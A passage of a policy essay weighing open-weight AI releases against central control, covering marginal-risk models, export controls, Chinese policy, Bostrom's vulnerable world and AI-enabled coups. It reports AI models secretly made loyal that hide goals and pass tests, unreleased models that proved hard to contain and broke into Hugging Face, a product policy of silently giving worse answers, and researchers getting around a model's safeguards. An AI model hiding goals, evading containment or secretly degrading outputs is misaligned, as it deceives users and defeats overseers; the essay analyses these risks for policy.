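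*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* criticises the whole approach. It argues that technologies have no fixed tendency to favour attack or defence, that even defensive ones such as missile defences can make war more likely, and that peace comes from statecraft. But it makes a partial exception for biotechnology, where it finds some defensive work very promising. The exception makes sense, because a rival state may feel threatened by a missile shield but has no reason to fear clean air in another country's schools.

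Very little of Buterin's programme depends on open weights. A filter or a test for viruses in sewage works equally well whoever controls the best AI. His preference for decentralised technology comes largely from his fear of concentrated power, which is a separate argument for open models.

Vaccine design is the most likely exception. The safeguards on closed models might block a virologist's questions just as they blocked Hugging Face's, and a laboratory in a poor country might struggle to get special access. An open model would avoid both problems. However, few laboratories can develop and test a vaccine, so a provider could realistically vet them all, but it could never vet everyone who maintains software or runs a network. Open weights therefore help defenders most against hacking and least against a pandemic, which is the only harm that fully fits the asymmetry argument.

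## What a release adds when the same capability can be had elsewhere

The asymmetry argument assumes that a lone attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere. Testing that assumption means estimating the added risk, often called marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a framework for doing this. An analyst starts with a specific threat and works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, and asks how hard the new harm would be to defend against. The paper concluded that the research of the time was not enough to establish the added risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

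The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, used the same test in 2024. Its *Public Safety* concluded that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. That conclusion is long out of date, but it still matters how much easier it is to alter an open model than to trick a closed one, which is one of the questions the paper left open.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the attacker could use instead. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a new open model. If an older open model gives a 0.9% chance, the release adds 0.1 percentage points. If the only alternative is a textbook that gives a 0.1% chance, the release adds 0.9 points.

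Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large increase in risk. If every new open model raises the risk by a tenth, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise to 0.39%.

"Bad people will get it anyway" implies that the added risk is close to zero, but people who say this rarely say when. Greenblatt estimates about 100,000 expected deaths a year, so releasing a model six months before another developer would publish an equally dangerous one still adds about 50,000 expected deaths.

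### Other ways to get the capability

The easiest substitute is a rival open model, which is free to download. Stealing a closed model's weights is much harder and would probably take an intelligence service or a well-placed insider. People can also use a closed model through stolen accounts or ones bought from intermediaries, and try to get around its safeguards, but the provider may notice and cut them off.

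Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Companies often distil their own models. For example, DeepSeek published six smaller distillations of R1 alongside the full model in January 2025. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's closed model without permission.

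*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning.

A lone attacker can't distil a frontier model, because that takes a huge number of requests and the hardware to train on the answers. But if a company distils one and publishes the resulting model, the attacker can download it. Distillation therefore shortens the time before a closed model's abilities reach everyone.

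### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Daniel Commey's theoretical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Defenders can too, but they are spread across many organisations and often have less money. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

If the developer withholds the model, each of the first two groups waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes the waiting times are exponential, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long the search has lasted. A group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70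 for defenders, giving average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, a rate of 0.95 per year could consist of 0.50 for rival open models, 0.25 for distillation, 0.10 for theft and 0.10 for misused accounts. If better security stopped all theft and distillation, the rate would fall to 0.60 and the average wait would rise from 1.05 to 1.67 years.

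Commey's first proposition concerns the total time each group has the capability if the developer withholds the model. Access now counts for more than access later, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Permanent access from today is then worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 years, and a group that has to find a substitute gets

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This comes to 2.09 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding therefore reduces defenders' access more than it reduces the adversaries'. According to the proposition, this happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

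The second proposition gives the expected capability that a release adds for each group after t years:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. A release adds nothing for someone who would have had a substitute by then, so the formula multiplies q by the chance of still having none. With q equal to 1 for everyone, the results are:

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunists with no other route |
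|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1 |

The advantage for defenders is fragile. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which changes the one-year figures to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were more than 28% more useful to adversaries than to defenders, release would add more for adversaries at one year.

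Most lone attackers belong in the last column. They can't break into a leading AI company or distil its model, and a closed provider may catch them if they misuse its service. There are exceptions, such as the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. But the argument that bad people will get the capability anyway is strongest for states, which have many ways to get it, and weakest for lone attackers, who are the concern of the asymmetry argument.

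The full unit in the last column is too high, though, because it assumes that no comparable open model will appear. When one does, a lone attacker can download it as easily as a state can. If the lone attacker can otherwise get the capability only through rival open models, at the invented rate of 0.50, the release adds 0.61 at one year, which is still more than it adds for either of the other groups.

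Rival models may also arrive much faster. In AISI's hacking tests, open models matched closed ones after four to seven months. If the average wait for a rival open model is six months, the rate is 2 a year and the release adds only 0.14 at one year. So the reply can work even for lone attackers, but only while other developers keep releasing open models.

The largest models also add less for opportunists because the hardware needed to run them is expensive. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3.

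### The rate above which release is better

Commey's third proposition specifies how quickly adversaries must find substitutes if release is to be better than control. Let H be the total future harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from today. Let G be the net value of everything else a release changes. It includes the gains for defenders and ordinary users, minus the harm done by opportunists and any lasting loss because nobody can recall the weights.

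Under control, the adversaries get a substitute eventually, so a release is responsible for only part of H. That part is H × ρ/(λ + ρ). Release is better when G is larger than this, which for positive G means

λ > ρ(H/G − 1)

If G is half of H, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. If G is a tenth of H, they would have to find one within about four months. At the baseline rate of 0.95, G has to be at least 27% of H for release to be better.

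Harm done by lone attackers reduces G. If it makes G negative, control is better no matter how quickly states find substitutes, so proof that Russia or North Korea would soon have the capability anyway would not change the decision.

Commey also used a more complicated version of the model to compare four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Strict control was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. How quickly adversaries found substitutes mattered less. Strict control was best in 25.3% of the cases where they were slowest and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities.

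The theoretical model fits ordinary crime better than a pandemic because it treats opportunistic misuse as a steady yearly loss rather than a rare and enormous one. The baseline also assumes no loss from political capture of a controlled system, though Commey also varied that assumption. The share of cases in which control was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7% across the range of possible losses from failures of control.

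### One willing developer is enough

The asymmetry argument applies to developers as well as attackers. A dangerous capability stays out of public hands only if every developer able to publish it holds back, so the developer most willing to publish it decides for everyone.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Even if everyone means well, the action goes ahead because the most optimistic person can take it alone.

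Suppose a release would do one unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly judge the release beneficial 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group in some way. In the example, the five developers could agree that each will publish only if their own estimate is above about 0.8, rather than zero. The chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%, while a release worth one unit of net benefit would still go ahead 98% of the time.

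This advice works less well for AI companies than for conscientious scientists, because companies publish weights partly for commercial reasons. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in an interview that the company could not enter the American market without being open, because "people just don't accept your API" (the interface through which customers use a closed model). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes this as one of several commercial reasons. A company with such reasons may publish even if it estimates the danger correctly.

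The developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors aren't independent either. If they all made exactly the same error, five developers would be no more likely than one to publish wrongly. Few developers are near the frontier, which also makes an agreement between them easier to imagine than one between thousands of scientists.

If everyone had to agree before anyone could publish a model, the most cautious developer or the most self-interested government would have a veto. A regime that feared its own citizens could block a model for everyone by calling it unsafe. A later developer also prevents much less harm by withholding a model once a comparable one is public, even if the first release was a mistake.

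### What a national ban or export controls could do

According to Cheung and Wang, the US government has no legal means of controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. A new licensing law might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

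Closed models are much easier to control than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

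A ban on American releases would currently keep little capability from attackers. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo is almost three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it is better at very long tasks. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models instead.

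American officials have increasingly talked about restricting Chinese models. In July, Uren (2026) thought the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to protect American investment in AI. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. But Zhou found in mid-October that the government had blacklisted none of the Chinese open-weight companies over distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

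Amodei's objection applies to restrictions of this kind, which mainly affect businesses that obey the law. A rule against hosting Chinese models could still hinder an attacker who would have to rent a ready-made copy. An older article in Just Security makes the related point that export controls on American open models would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

Controls on chips are more promising, because a developer needs a lot of computing power to train a frontier model. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding them by renting advanced chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote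 Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to measure any delay it causes.

Chip controls can slow the training of the next model, but as Commey points out, they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. They may even encourage it to publish. Cheung and Wang attribute China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as America. When a company publishes a model, developers elsewhere can improve it, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

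Some critics of a ban want safety rules instead. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but rejects any exemption from duties to reduce risk. American rules could bind American developers and companies that offer Chinese models in the United States, but they could not force a developer in Beijing to test a model before publishing it.

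### Whether China might restrict releases itself

Because most of the leading open developers are Chinese, Beijing could restrict the supply of open models far more than Washington could. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Stanford researcher Graham Webster says the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

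Chinese officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to consider restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (July 2026). At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system. Developers would register basic models with the authorities, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear on national security would mostly stay closed. Cheung and Wang think the idea is gaining support, but it had not become law by August.

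In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", and many observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech. Webster expects Beijing to restrict releases only if security risks that it can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. A laboratory demonstration that AI can help design a new pathogen might persuade Beijing to restrict releases, though officials could instead require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data.

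Webster also suggests that Chinese officials may feel able to wait. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first, and Chinese officials can then decide whether to block the next release. Waiting would work for a danger that shows up quickly in closed models, but it would work badly if those models' safeguards kept attackers from using a capability, because the first clear evidence might then come after an open release.

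Companies may also withhold models for their own reasons. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably to sell access through its cloud business, but went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November suggests that the Chinese government was still allowing the release of the strongest models.

One Chinese proposal would have a particularly large effect on the risk a release adds. Cheung and Wang report that the scholar Huang Li wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, including those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. If Beijing adopted the proposal, the most likely substitute for a dangerous American model would disappear, and an American developer could no longer assume that a lone attacker would soon get the same help from a Chinese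 model.

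## Central control of AI as a single point of failure

Keeping a dangerous model away from lone attackers usually leaves it with a company and the government that can give that company orders. Commey's baseline set the political risk of this arrangement at zero. Many supporters of open weights consider it the biggest risk, because someone who wants to rule everybody might need to take over only one institution.

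### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for much stronger central control comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

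Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, because others would have discovered it independently, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal. In his optimistic version, bombs destroy many cities and governments keep order by raiding homes, paying informers and executing people who own the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down completely.

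The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

- States cannot police people closely enough to make serious crimes almost impossible.
- No institution can reliably get countries to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
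- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In Bostrom's hypothesis, "devastation" means an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, or 40 times the 30 million deaths that Greenblatt used for a pandemic. A lone attacker could therefore do terrible harm with an open model even if the hypothesis is false.

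Bostrom describes a case that would meet his definition. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects halting all technological progress as unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right, though he favours slowing especially dangerous research. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

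To see why, suppose 10,000 people are willing, and the number needed to cause devastation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number who are willing prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed, and the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%. Stopping half of the 200 attackers in the earlier example nearly halved the risk because each had only a 0.1% chance of success. Bostrom instead has in mind weapons so easy to use that almost everyone who tries will succeed.

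The two remedies he takes most seriously are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts to prepare an attack. In his thought experiment, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The world would also need global governance, because an attacker could work in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

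Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure", and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a new danger might give only days or hours of warning. But he concedes that even this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He does not judge whether the protection is worth these risks.

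In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

### How one controller compares with three

Supporters of open weights can also use the asymmetry argument against central control. One captured controller may be enough for tyranny, while everybody else's safety depends on that controller staying trustworthy year after year. A controller is captured when somebody gains control of the institution and uses its AI to take or keep power illegitimately. Capture is a best-shot outcome, like mass harm by lone attackers, because only one attempt has to succeed.

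Suppose the central controller of AI has a 0.5% chance of being captured each year. The chance that it avoids capture for 50 years is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of capture. Nobody has measured the yearly risk, and the result depends heavily on it. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a 5% chance of capture over 50 years, and a yearly risk of 2% gives 64%.

Dividing control among three institutions could raise or lower the risk of someone seizing power, depending on whether one institution is enough to do it. Suppose each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of falling to plotters. If plotters need only one, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. If they need all three, it is 0.005³, or one in eight million.

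| Arrangement | Chance of tyranny per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.5% | 22% |
| Three controllers, any one of which can seize power | 1.5% | 53% |
| Three controllers, and plotters must capture all of them in the same year | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Three controllers, and plotters can capture them one at a time and keep them | rises over time | 1.1% |

The figure of one in eight million is far too reassuring because it is based on the assumption that any captured controller is free again by the next year. If plotters can keep the controllers they capture, the chance that they hold all three within 50 years is 0.22³, or about 1.1%.

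It also assumes that the three captures are independent. The Soviet Union had three briefcases for authorising a nuclear launch, and Bostrom notes that the plotters held all of them at one point in the coup of August 1991. Three AI companies in one country likewise answer to the same president, courts and legislature. Suppose a single event, such as an emergency decree, has a 0.1% chance each year of putting all three under one person. That is 8,000 times the chance of three independent captures, and it gives a 5% risk over 50 years.

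Whether each controller can stop the others matters more than how many controllers there are. Bostrom suggests that his surveillance system should need permission from several independent parties before it can run. This would make abuse harder, but each party could also delay the system when it was needed to stop a real attack.

The opening post in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that the United States and China will end up sharing control. It expresses hope that even a few generous controllers could protect everybody else by threatening the other controllers with the same devastating weapons. That would work only if the generous ones kept their weapons, and anyone planning to seize power would have good reason to disarm them first.

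### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Existing institutions make coups difficult, and the yearly risk of a coup depends on whether AI would weaken those institutions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that it would. They think AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies. Central control would give these people control of the best models.

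One route is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which would replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. This could begin without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to deploy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order.

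The head of an AI company could also seize power by instructing its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would make their successors loyal in the same way, until some of them ran military systems. They would appear to respect the law and would pass the army's tests until the coup began. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Overseers could find such loyalties very hard to detect, especially if the company's technology were well ahead of theirs.

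The remaining route to seizing power is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few people with that access could use millions of copies to plan political strategy, design weapons without employees who might blow the whistle, or hack into robots that the army already uses. They might not need the support of most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

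Open weights would protect against some of these routes much more than others. They would make access to powerful AI less exclusive if the open models were nearly as good as the closed ones. Outsiders could practise finding secret loyalties in open models, but they could not inspect a closed model that the army used. Open weights would do nothing to stop a president from filling the army with obedient robots. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, but users can remove that training from an open model.

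They recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent institutions, that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. The aim is to make plotters need the help of several controllers instead of one. They argue that a single leading project makes a coup considerably more likely, but that competition between several doesn't remove the danger, though Davidson thinks a few projects may be enough.

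They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. With that exception, their advice does not refute Bostrom's argument, because the risk of an engineered pandemic might make central control necessary.

### How Washington cut off two models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make a closed model unavailable. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order against both models. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody.

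Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while a few trusted organisations get Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for cyberdefence work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain its models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government ordered the restrictions after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. iTnews also reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

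Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that several weaker models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The government did not publish the order or the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department often sends companies private letters about particular exports, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A congressional letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked on what principle the department was distinguishing between advanced models.

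Some technologists blamed Anthropic because it had warned so often about the dangers of its own models. According to a Financial Times count cited in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five of every 1,000 words the company used in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In an essay published the day before the order, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He also warned in the essay that states could use AI for mass surveillance, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

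On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

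People who worry about misuse can see an advantage of closed models here. Officials thought a model was dangerous, and within hours nobody outside the company could use it. Officials could not have cut off access to the existing copies of Kimi K2.7 in this way.

But the order also cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. They included the National Security Agency, America's electronic intelligence service, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The administration did not use the order to silence opponents or stay in power, and it gave way after 18 days of talks and criticism. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that tyranny is likely, but it does show fairly well that one government department can switch off a leading closed model without first explaining why in public.

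It also shows why rival companies may not be independent controllers. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI said it would at first limit its new GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, after talks with officials. It added that it did not want government reviews of access to become permanent. Two competing companies had thus accepted limits from the same government within a month.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

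The June order followed another dispute, over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic's contracts forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company said Claude was not ready to be used safely for either, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

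In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials feared a supplier able to change Claude's safeguards and weights might one day make it stop working. They cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

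President Trump and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. In August the California court set aside one of the two designations. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

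In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a kill switch, the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions forever.

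Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, punishing one company could pressure the others to comply, and having several suppliers would place little independent restraint on the military.

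In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

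The Pentagon and Anthropic both fear a single point of failure. The Pentagon doesn't want its operations to depend on a private company, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Anthropic doesn't want its model to help the state watch its own citizens. An open-weight model would solve the Pentagon's problem because no supplier could alter the army's copy, but it would make Anthropic's problem worse because the supplier also couldn't object to how the army used it.

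### Stronger models that the public cannot use

Exclusive access may already be growing. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI prototype meant only for internal research.

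A company that can't control a model has a good reason not to release it. But the longer the company uses the model internally, the longer a few people have abilities that nobody else can match or even examine. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag usually leave out unreleased models, so an open-weight model three months behind the best public model could be much further behind the best model in existence.

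Outsiders learn little about a company's current internal models from the published weights of an older one. They would learn more from the measures that Davidson and his co-authors propose, such as requiring companies to report what their internal models can do and how they use their computing power. These measures would also help lone attackers far less than publishing the weights would.

### Two defenders of wider access

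Mark Zuckerberg made concentrated control of AI his main theme in August 2026, when he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. He wants technology "in everybody's hands" to provide checks and balances, and Meta announced new open-weight models at the same time. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead.

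Meta has a commercial interest in this position, and its plans only partly match it. Zuckerberg expects people to get free or affordable AI through Meta's service, with an auction to distribute computing power. He promises a private mode in which not even Meta could see what users ask. That would protect them from spying, but Meta could still withdraw the service, or a government could order it to. Only people who run the published weights on machines they control would avoid that danger. Zuckerberg also needs to explain how people with these models would restrain a government that has better ones.

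The computer scientist Andy Konwinski makes a more cautious case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons, and does not want "openness at all costs". But he objects that a few companies now decide who can do research at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski writes that the company's leaders may mean well but that "good intentions are not a governance system", and he still objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

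He compares AI with the early internet, which grew on open technical standards that no single company owned. The comparison supports his claim that openness encourages innovation but is weaker on safety, because nobody can learn to make a virus from a standard for sending messages between computers.

Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, a large shared institution where scientists from universities and companies could work with the best models and enough computing power. He expects it to have less money than the largest companies but hopes it would find methods they overlook. The commons could also give many more experts the means to look for dangerous flaws or hidden loyalties in these models.

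Whether the institution would also help lone attackers would depend on what it published. If it released the weights of every model, it would create the same risks as any other open-weight developer. If it gave access only to researchers it had vetted, it would avoid most of those risks but become another controller. It could restrain the other controllers only if it stayed independent of them, which would be difficult if it relied on companies and the government for money.

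## Why resisting a regime takes many people, and whether local AI makes it easier

If courts, legislatures and rival companies all fail to stop someone from seizing power, the public has to do it. Supporters of open weights hope that people with their own AI would be better at this. According to the asymmetry argument, the AI would help only if many people acted together, and they probably wouldn't. Social scientists have long studied why people fail to act together.

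### Why a sensible person might stay at home

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the standard explanation of why people who share an interest often don't act on it. People can enjoy a public good, such as a fairer government, without helping to win it, and in a large group one person's effort makes almost no difference to the result. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act unless someone forces their members to, or the members get a private reward for taking part, such as cheap insurance from a trade union.

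Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this reasoning to uprisings. Overthrowing a dictator benefits everybody, including people who hid indoors, but only those who took part risk prison or death. In simplified form, a purely selfish person joins if

Δp × G + R > C

Here G is what a free government is worth to that person, Δp is how much their joining raises the chance of success, R is any private reward for taking part, and C is the expected harm from injury or punishment.

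Suppose living in a free country is worth $1 million to a shopkeeper, and joining a resistance movement would raise its chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The shopkeeper's expected benefit from joining is $10. If joining also brings a 1% chance of a prison term that the shopkeeper would pay $200,000 to avoid, the expected cost is $2,000, so a selfish shopkeeper stays home. Yet if ten million people each value freedom at $1 million, that decision deprives the country of $100 million in expected benefit.

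Safety alone doesn't change this much. A tool that cut the risk of prison to a tenth would lower the expected cost to $200, still 20 times the benefit. Worse oppression doesn't change it much either, because doubling G adds only $10. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, thinks this part of Tullock's analysis holds up, and that nobody can consistently infer the chance of a successful uprising from how badly off people are. But he also finds that Tullock overlooked revolutions that grow unintentionally out of actions requiring little personal sacrifice.

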